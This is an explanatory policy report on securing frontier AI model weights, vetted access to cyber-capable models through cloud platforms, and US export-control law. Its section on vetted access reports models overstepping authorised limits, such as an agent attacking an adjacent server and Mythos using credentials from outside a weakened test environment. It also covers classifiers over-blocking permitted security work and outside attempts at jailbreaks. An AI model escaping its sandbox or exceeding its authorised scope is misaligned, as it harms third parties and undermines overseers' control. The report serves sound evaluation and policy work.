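RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, began work on a standard in March 2025. Its participants include decision-makers from AI laboratories, data-centre operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

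The group's first draft, version 0.1, came out in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips, and leaves many other controls for later versions.

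Under the draft, a company would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would stay there in "weight enclaves", each in a single building and running only code that the company had tested and signed. Each enclave would have a physical limit on how much data could leave it, and staff would have to move anything over that limit on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

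This design suits a company that uses its best model internally for AI research, the main use the draft is meant for, but not a model sold over the internet. A customer's request to Fable 5 has to reach a machine that holds the weights, and the isolated network would block it. RAND made an exception to its SL5 isolation rule for models in commercial use, but said that serving customers at SL5 would need further research, so the highest security grade is largely incompatible with public release for now.

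### Weights in a cloud provider's data centre

When a cloud provider serves a model from its own data centre, the weights sit on the provider's hardware. This can make them safer, because a large provider is likely to guard its buildings better than a young AI company could. RAND counts cloud providers' data centres among the physical protections at SL1. But it also lists a company's suppliers among the routes to its weights, and at SL3 it expects the suppliers' security to be in line with the company's own. A developer with excellent security in its own offices would still fall short of SL3 if it put the weights on a platform protected only to SL2.

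Many security duties are divided between the cloud provider and the developer according to what each controls. The provider owns the building and the machines, so it has to guard the entrances, vet the technicians and maintain the underlying software. The developer decides how many copies of the weights exist and which of its employees may use them. Either company could hold the encryption keys or watch for unusual copying, so they need to settle in their contract who does which. Otherwise each company may assume the other is doing it.

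In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI named Microsoft as its technology partner and said it gave third parties access through an API so that the weights "remain controlled". But API access does not protect the weights from an employee of the cloud provider who can reach the servers.

Encryption protects stored weights from such an employee, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Someone who controls the machine might then be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip keeps the decrypted weights in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read, and produces cryptographic proof of the code it is running. The developer can set its systems to release the decryption key only after checking that proof. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed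 that this was the right next step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use. The EU code calls for it "as appropriate".

Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial AI chips still fell short of what SL5 requires. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the protected area depends partly on the machine's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Chip makers also don't promise protection against physical attacks, and a cloud provider's staff can physically reach the machines. Confidential computing can therefore reduce how much a developer has to trust the provider's administrators, but the developer still has to trust anyone who can open the server.

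Google develops its own models and also sells those of other developers, such as Anthropic. Google DeepMind protects its models with the company's common security infrastructure, which Google tests by trying to break in. This is useful evidence about Google's own models, but it doesn't show how Google divides security duties with other developers. NIST may provide a common baseline for agreements on those duties. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that NIST has released a first public draft of security recommendations for data centres built to train and run AI models.

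### Who checks a claimed level?

None of these schemes generally requires a company to get outside certification before claiming a level. RAND's lists call for external reviews at SL2 and, at SL3, for an elite external team that tries to break in with access to the system's design and code. But a company that adopts only RAND's goals, as Google DeepMind does, is not obliged to follow those lists. The EU code requires independent security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate. Even in the SL5 draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager approves its secure facilities.

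Public claims about the levels companies have reached are therefore hard to assess. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a policy paper from July 2025, asserts that no company met SL3 at the time. If that was right, every frontier developer was vulnerable to criminal syndicates and its own employees. But the assertion is not based on an audit, and it was made nine months before Google DeepMind adopted SL2+.

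## Who may use which version of a model, and how do the cloud platforms enforce it?

Weight security is meant to stop outsiders from running a model without its safeguards. But some customers need a version with fewer safeguards for legitimate work, such as testing a bank's defences. Developers must decide which customers to trust with it, and when those customers buy through a cloud platform, the provider must help enforce that decision.

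### One model, two versions

Project Glasswing began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. On 2 June, Anthropic offered access to 150 more organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack would do enormous damage, such as power, water and telecoms companies. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

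A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and let the Glasswing partners upgrade to Mythos 5, which is the same model at the same price but without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, without the biology safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. The launch post calls this version Fable 5 in one place and Mythos 5 in another.

The separation between the two versions therefore depends heavily on Fable 5's classifiers. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but the testers didn't try to get around them. Outside researchers did try, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test.

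### What Fable 5 blocks

The classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into the four groups that Anthropic described in July 2026.

| Category | Example | How the classifiers should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sabotaging a water plant through its control systems | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Turning a software flaw into a working attack during an authorised test | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts |
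| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services a company exposes to the internet | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Searching a company's logs for signs of a break-in | Allow, so any block is probably a mistake |

Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as ways to evade detection software. Anthropic prohibits them anyway because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

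Finding flaws in software can fall into either dual-use group, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. The boundary therefore moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. It is also hard to apply, because a user who asks Fable 5 to check code doesn't know in advance which flaws it contains, and a classifier can't identify them from the request.

Anthropic handles this uncertainty with a safety margin, made up of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. The margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks, since a user who gets slightly past the classifiers may get answers only to harmless requests within it.

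At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, a figure that includes people who never ask about security. Anthropic warns that people who use Fable 5 for routine security work should expect many more interruptions. The classifier it added before the model's return in July also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

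The margin also affected independent testers. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 per cent. Buyers who saw a Fable 5 score on such a test might have been seeing the older model's results.

Anthropic has since made its cyber safeguards interrupt users less often. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it said that some users could see roughly 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Anthropic says that cyber blocks fell by about another 60 per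 cent in early testing of Fable 5.2, released in November. It also says the safeguards are as robust as before, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported. If they are, most of the requests that Fable 5.1 blocked didn't need blocking.

### What happens to a blocked request

On Claude.ai and Anthropic's other applications, blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, but blocked biology requests now go to a newer model, Claude Opus 5. The conversation stays on the substitute model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check the files and web pages the model reads, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious.

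The fallback isn't automatic for companies that use the API. Their software gets a message that the model has stopped, and their programmers have to arrange for another model to take over. Anthropic can switch models on its own servers if a customer sets this up, but according to its instructions, this option isn't available for Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock, so customers there have to build the switch into their own software.

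Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model answers, including those about biology, because false-positive rates are lowest in those categories. It doesn't charge for blocked cyber requests, which suggests that it is less confident in those blocks.

### Vetted access at Anthropic

Glasswing was a list of partners that Anthropic drew up with the US government. In October 2026, Anthropic created a more systematic way to get access to Mythos by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only less capable models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers.

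| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Most users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

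All three tiers include Mythos, with safeguards adjusted to the tier. In early June only about 200 organisations had access to a Mythos model. By October an independent researcher on a paid plan could apply with a passport and might get an answer in two days. Knowing that somebody has Mythos is therefore much less informative than it was in June. A researcher with Defense Access and a testing firm with Red Team Access use the same model, but only the firm should be able to get help with developing exploits.

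Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage and any request that states a malicious purpose in every tier, even the highest. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing partners move into that tier without a new review for the models they already use.

Applicants for Red Team Access must show that attacking systems is their job. A testing firm can do this with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. Applicants must also attest that they have certain security controls, including phishing-resistant logins, background checks and company-controlled devices. These controls matter because a criminal who stole an approved tester's account would get the same access as the tester. But an attestation is only the applicant's word, and a careless company could give it without meeting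 the standard.

Anthropic also considers where an applicant operates and whom it serves. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company may refuse an organisation that a government could force to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. A security firm needs separate approval before it uses Mythos on a client's systems. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves.

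The only way to use Mythos without joining the programme is through Anthropic's Enterprise plan, which lets companies run it inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs.

### Vetted access at OpenAI

OpenAI also offers different versions to the public and to vetted users, but it trains a specialised model for the most sensitive work. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. Members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which has had two tiers since August 2026, can get more help with cyber work. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives them models trained for tasks such as exploit development. OpenAI checks members' identities, monitors their use and requires legal attestations, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with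 GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*.

Members of Daybreak Red get far more help with offensive work than members of Daybreak Blue. In August, OpenAI tested its models on requests for this kind of work, such as getting past a login system or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading general-purpose model, completed 1.5 per cent of them for the public and 2 per cent for members of Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, completed 95 per cent.

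Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. TechCrunch reported the complaint, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI's test results support their complaint for offensive work, where Daybreak Blue made almost no difference. The test didn't cover finding and repairing flaws, the work OpenAI recommends that tier for.

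On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to a small group of Daybreak Red customers. By default, the model accepts API requests only from networks the customer has registered as approved. OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

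Even when the user has been vetted, a model may overstep on its own. For example, an agent that a tester asks to attack one server might also break into the server next to it. When OpenAI tested its models without their usual safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its limits in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Anthropic ran a harsher test, in which a model could solve most tasks only by escaping from a deliberately weakened test environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, Help Net Security reported. The tests are too different to show which company's model oversteps less often, but both companies evidently take the problem seriously.

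Google also competes for security customers. International Business Times Australia describes vetted programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic but none at Google. Google takes part in Anthropic's programme by selling access to Claude models through its cloud.

### What the cloud providers do

Any customer of Amazon Bedrock can use Fable 5 without special vetting. To use Mythos through a cloud platform, a customer needs Anthropic's approval. An administrator creates an Anthropic account, links it to the company's cloud account and applies in Anthropic's Verification Portal. To link the accounts, the administrator runs a command that proves they control the cloud account, so the cloud provider helps to establish who the customer is.

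AWS may also help decide who gets access. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, Bedrock sets its own access criteria for each Claude model and requires verification for Mythos. Anthropic doesn't say there whether AWS separately checks customers that Anthropic has already approved.

The three platforms differ in what they offer a vetted customer and in how they handle the data.

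| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud Agent Platform | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted cyber access | Only for customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, described below | All three tiers | All three tiers, once the customer has deployed a Claude model |
| Where customers can use the models | Fable 5.1 in 27 regions through global routing, Mythos 5 in Northern Virginia only | Locations such as the EU, the US or global | Anthropic's set-up steps name no regions |
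| Data kept to detect misuse | For Fable, up to 30 days inside AWS | For vetted access, the customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic | Anthropic's general rule of at least 30 days |

Since June, Anthropic has required customers to let it or the cloud provider keep their prompts and the model's answers, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. A criminal could split an attack into ten harmless-looking requests and send each from a different account, and a classifier that checks each request separately would miss the pattern. The rule applies even to customers who previously had zero data retention, an arrangement under which nobody stores prompts or answers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the six Fable and Mythos versions the rule covers and extends it to every cloud platform.

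To follow this rule, Bedrock required customers in June to agree that their data would leave AWS's security boundary and go to Anthropic. Now AWS keeps the data, its own staff may review it, and Anthropic doesn't receive it, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Bedrock blocks requests to Fable unless the customer has switched on this review. If Bedrock routes a request to another region, the data stays in that region, which matters to a company that must keep its data in one country.

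The published rules are not entirely consistent. Anthropic requires data to be kept for at least 30 days, while AWS promises to keep it for up to 30 days. AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* model card still tells customers to agree to share their data with Anthropic, although AWS says elsewhere that it no longer supports such sharing. Anthropic said in October that it restricted vetted access on Bedrock because the platform did not yet support human review of automated safety flags. AWS now describes human review by its own staff, but Anthropic's later instructions keep the restriction. AWS may have added the review since October, or its review process may not meet Anthropic's requirements.

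Some customers can't accept any of these arrangements, for example because the law restricts who may see their clients' records. Anthropic worked with AWS, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 customers on an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the monitoring data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems search it for misuse, and the customer's staff review whatever the systems find. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a plan to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

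This would work well against a thief who has stolen an employee's password, because the employer wants to catch the thief. It would work less well if the employer were misusing the model, because the employer would be reviewing its own conduct. Anthropic's classifiers would still block requests as they arrived.

Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention. In October, only Bedrock customers with an exemption from data retention could join the Cyber Verification Program there. It is therefore possible that nobody stored the conversations of Bedrock's vetted customers, even though these customers can ask for the most dangerous help.

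### Where the classifiers run

Neither Anthropic's guide to Bedrock nor AWS's retention rules specify where the classifiers run. Anthropic says the classifiers apply to all Fable and Mythos traffic on every platform, and that its staff have no access to the Bedrock servers that run the models. The most likely explanation is that AWS runs the classifiers next to the model, using software Anthropic supplies, but the public documents don't confirm this.

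An update on 6 August 2026 gives this explanation some support. Anthropic changed its biology classifier for its own services that day and listed Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry as still to follow. If one central system had checked every request, the change could have reached all customers at once. Each platform seems to have its own copy, which somebody has to update. A jailbreak might then fail on Claude.ai but still work through a cloud platform.

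### Following one request

Suppose a bank's red team, which attacks the bank's own systems to test them, wants to use Mythos 5.2 through Google Cloud. An administrator links the bank's Google Cloud project in the Verification Portal and applies for Red Team Access. The bank provides evidence of its security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate, and shows that its testers are qualified. It also confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but is taking longer because of high demand. If the bank qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that tier while it waits.

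After approval, the administrator turns on the tier for the project, accepts a safety addendum in Google's catalogue of models and turns on data sharing with Anthropic. Mythos becomes available about five business days after approval. The bank may give access to at most 75 people. On Anthropic's developer console, a customer that exceeds the limit loses access for all its teams until it removes the extra users. Anthropic's set-up steps for Google Cloud don't include a way to count users, so it isn't clear how anyone enforces the limit there.

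A tester now asks Mythos to write an exploit for a flaw in the bank's website. Fable 5.2 should block this request. With Red Team Access, the classifiers should let it through and Mythos should answer, although Anthropic warns that the classifiers still sometimes block permitted work. The steps Anthropic describes don't require the tester to prove that the bank approved this particular test. Anthropic relies on the confirmation the bank gave when it applied.

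The request and the answer are then stored for the misuse checks. In its October instructions, Anthropic calls this both data retention with Google and data sharing with Anthropic, so it is unclear whether one or both companies hold the conversation. Automated systems search for signs of misuse, and by default a person reviews what they flag.

If the bank used Bedrock instead, it would need to be eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards before it could get vetted access. On Foundry, it would deploy a Claude model, link its Azure subscription and turn on the tier in Anthropic's portal. The bank's choice of cloud provider can therefore determine whether its testers get the model, even though Anthropic would judge the team on the same evidence either way.

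### Who can switch a model off?

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a vetted customer's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A customer can also cut off its own staff. For example, if a company forbids data retention throughout its AWS accounts, none of those accounts can use Fable unless the company has an exemption.

A developer needs the cloud provider's cooperation to withdraw a model entirely from a cloud platform. When US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users (InfoQ, 2026). AWS runs the Bedrock servers, so it is the company that can stop them from serving a model. The contract between the two companies would determine whether AWS could refuse such a request or withdraw a Claude model against Anthropic's wishes.

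The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The vetting it has since introduced would only partly solve that problem. Individual applicants must show official photo identification, but Anthropic accepts a driver's licence, which often doesn't show nationality. An organisation must give details of the business and of the person applying, and up to 75 people may then use the model under Red Team Access.

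## When does export-control law apply to a hosted AI model?

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026 because US export-control law can treat dealings with a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) points out that the regulations' definition of an export dates from a time of physical shipments. That definition fits hosted models badly. The customer receives answers while the weights stay on the server, so lawyers disagree about whether the provider has exported anything.

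### The statute and the regulations

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the president control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of "items", which are commodities, software and technology. The president acts mainly through the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS keeps a list of controlled items, the Commerce Control List, and gives each entry a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECRA also covers certain high-risk activities of US persons, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office.

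A company generally needs a licence only if the regulations cover the item, the company moves or releases it in a way the law controls, and the regulations require a licence for that item, destination, user or use. The regulations cover everything located in the United States, US-origin items anywhere, and some foreign products that contain US parts or depend on US technology. They exclude published software and technology, so they generally don't cover weights that anyone can download.

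Closed weights on a server in Virginia are in the United States, but export-control law applies to them only if they also count as an item. The statute defines technology as "information, in tangible or intangible form, necessary for the development, production or use" of something else, such as a commodity or software. Instructions for making a missile part clearly qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that giving someone access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology too.

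| Term | Meaning | Example with model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States | A developer copies its weights from Virginia to Germany |
| Reexport | Sending an item from one foreign country to another | A German partner sends the weights on to India |
| In-country transfer | A change of user or use within one foreign country | The German partner hands the weights to another German company |
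| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | An Indian engineer in California opens the file of weights |

A deemed export counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so the developer in the last example needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same weights to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so any licence requirement would end if the engineer got a green card. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read.

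### A licence requirement by letter

BIS usually changes its rules by publishing the changes, but the regulations also allow it to tell one company by letter that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It can be confidential and needs no public notice or comment, so other companies may never learn what it covers. The letter that restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became public because Bloomberg published it four days later.

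Commerce based that letter on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows such letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

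The military-intelligence provision is a poor fit for Commerce's letter, which applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including a Canadian lawyer with no link to any intelligence service. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement because of that concern.

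A letter under section 744.22(b) may also not reach a hosted model, because the provision lets BIS require a licence only for specific exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If answering a query is none of these, a letter can't make it one. A company that doubts the government's theory still has a strong reason to comply, since Commerce enforces the regulations with civil and criminal penalties.

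BIS could instead set a public control. Mayer Brown suggests using ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that BIS has not yet classified permanently. Every developer could then see which technical features led to a licence requirement, information they can't get from a letter to a competitor.

### The control on model weights, 2025 to 2026

The United States had a public export control on model weights for a time. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It restricted the spread of advanced chips and created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models.

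The new entry covered a model if its developer had used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, counting later fine-tuning. BIS believed no existing model had reached that level but expected some to do so soon. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), exporters needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would presume denial for destinations outside a list of favoured countries. The rule also covered weights produced abroad if the developer had trained them on certain chips subject to US controls.

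Open weights were exempt, and so were some closed models. A company could train a published model further and keep the result outside ECCN 4E091 if the extra training used no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than the most powerful published one. Each larger open-weight release could therefore exempt closed models from the control, much as it can exempt them from the security duties in the EU's code of practice.

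The diffusion rule also covered rented computers. A Chinese company that trained a model on a US provider's machines would end up with the weights, wherever the machines were. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) explains that BIS therefore presumed that certain cloud services for such customers would lead to an unauthorised export of controlled weights. The export in that case was the customer taking the trained model, and the rule did not extend the weights control to ordinary queries to a hosted model.

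In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it. A year later, GAO found that Commerce had only begun the process and that the rule was still legally in force, although Harvard Law Review describes it as rescinded from the time of the announcement. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned that companies that had relied on the announcement still faced some legal risk, because the government has five years to pursue violations of ECRA.

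ECCN 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. It would have been an awkward basis for the restrictions because Commerce had promised not to enforce it, and because it controlled weights, whereas the letter also restricted access to the models.

A new BIS rule finally removed the entry and the related provision on foreign-trained weights on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists both among the deleted parts of the diffusion rule. Closed weights now fall under the general regulations, where an item without its own entry usually needs no licence unless it is going to an embargoed country, a blacklisted customer or a prohibited use. BIS can add a licence requirement by letter at any time. The most advanced chips have specific entries and conditions that apply worldwide,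 so export law now controls the hardware that runs a frontier model more tightly than the model itself.

### Is a query an export?

BIS had answered similar questions about cloud computing several times before June 2026.

| Year | Question | BIS's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Does a company that rents out computing power export what the customer makes with it? | No, the provider of the computing power is not the exporter |
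| 2011 | Does a cloud provider need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can reach customers' controlled data? | No, because the provider is not the exporter of that data |
| 2014 | Does a company export software when foreigners use it online? | No, provided they don't download it |
| 2016 | Does any access to technology count as a release? | No, a brief look may reveal nothing, and merely possible access is not a release |

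BIS gave the first three answers as advisory opinions and the last in a published rule. In 2009, it reasoned that a provider of computing power is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The 2014 opinion addresses the situation closest to a hosted model, since someone who queries Fable 5 uses software on another company's machine and downloads only the answers. But the opinions depend on their facts, and BIS wrote them long before it had to consider a service that could write a working cyberattack on request.

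Some law firms took the broad view after June. Steptoe wrote that a company needs a federal licence to supply a controlled model to foreigners in other countries, and that letting a foreigner use it in the United States is a deemed export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for internal tools that might give foreign employees indirect access to the models. Both firms were writing for clients who had to act at once. They explain how to comply with the government's position more than why it is right, and neither shows how an answer to a prompt releases the model.

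The government has a better argument when users distill a model, because training another model on its answers transfers some of its abilities. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If access lets a foreign company reproduce part of the model, Commerce could argue that the access amounts to a release.

Harvard Law Review answers by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which is similarly laborious. A skilled programmer can sometimes do this, though imperfectly, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users, who extract nothing. It is less persuasive for a laboratory that sends millions of prompts to copy a model, but a rule aimed at that laboratory wouldn't need to cover every foreigner.

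The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer might also be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item, a possibility Harvard Law Review discusses. For example, a model might give a foreign user detailed instructions for producing a controlled weapon component. The theory doesn't depend on whether the weights reached the user, because the answer certainly did. It could support restricting particular answers, but it gives much less support to the June letter, in which Commerce controlled two whole models without naming any items their answers would help develop.

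Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review both regard the government's position as novel and doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the letter conflicts with all three advisory opinions, which were still on BIS's website. It also points to a pending bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power. Senator Dave McCormick, one of the bill's sponsors, said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreigners used advanced US chips remotely. The existing text favours the critics, though Congress may propose a bill to clarify an existing power as well as to create a new one.

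The June letter led to a lawsuit, but the case ended before a court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that a model and its answers might be "informational materials", which a different statute shields from some controls. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

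### The November rule and the bills in Congress

The rule that removed ECCN 4E091 also restricts remote access to advanced chips. Under the new section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to send certain chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That is less than half of what the diffusion rule let companies ship without a licence as a small order.

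BIS attached this control to exported hardware. If a data centre in Malaysia already has the chips and starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer of the chips. This control has a firmer legal basis than the June letter had, because the chips did leave the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still questions whether BIS can impose all of the rule without a new statute, since parts of it seem to regulate the service of providing computing power.

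BIS also maintains that part of this was already law. It says exporting chips on behalf of a Chinese company has required a licence even when the company only uses a foreign data centre remotely, provided it takes more than half the computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the idea that the restriction had existed unnoticed since 2023. The dispute is about chips, but it shows that BIS is willing to read remote use into older rules that don't mention it.

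The November rule doesn't generally treat a query to a hosted model as an export. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a legal alert from 20 November, concludes that the rule narrows BIS's older position on cloud services without overturning it. The rule does come close to hosted models in that its licence requirement extends to remote access used to train or supply models for companies from the restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also gives BIS a new power to send "is informed" letters about data centres.

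The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would give BIS clearer authority. Under the House version, BIS could regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service". If a model's weights are an item, that wording seems broad enough to cover queries to the model. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which items and users need a licence. The Senate version refers more specifically to training dangerous models, including ones capable of offensive cyber operations. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that this version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

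The Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. In July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) had suggested that the Act might become law as part of the annual defence bill. Congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three export-control measures to the defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but the Act was not among them. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

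### Three cases

If a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract, and the model runs on servers in Virginia, only the summary leaves the United States under BIS's 2014 opinion, so Anthropic needs no licence. If Commerce sent Anthropic another letter like the one in June, the lawyer would probably lose access at once, and a court might not decide whether the letter was valid until much later.

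The answer could be different if the user worked for a Chinese military-intelligence agency. Even if the query were not an export, Freshfields notes that US persons may need a licence to support certain activities abroad. The Treasury Department's economic sanctions might also apply.

Suppose an Indian citizen works in California on a temporary visa. If she works at a bank and uses Fable 5 there, she sees only its answers, so on BIS's traditional view neither the bank nor Anthropic releases technology to her. If she works at Anthropic and handles the weights, Anthropic probably makes a deemed export to India. That export would usually need no licence today, because the Control List no longer has an entry for weights. During the June restrictions, Anthropic's foreign employees could neither use the models nor handle their weights, because the letter covered any release of the models to them.

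If the same engineer maintained servers for a cloud provider, the 2011 opinion might help her employer. In it, BIS reasoned that the provider was not the exporter of its customers' technology, which here would be Anthropic's weights. But the opinion concerned the provider's duties, so Anthropic might still have to consider whether putting the weights where she could read them counted as releasing them.

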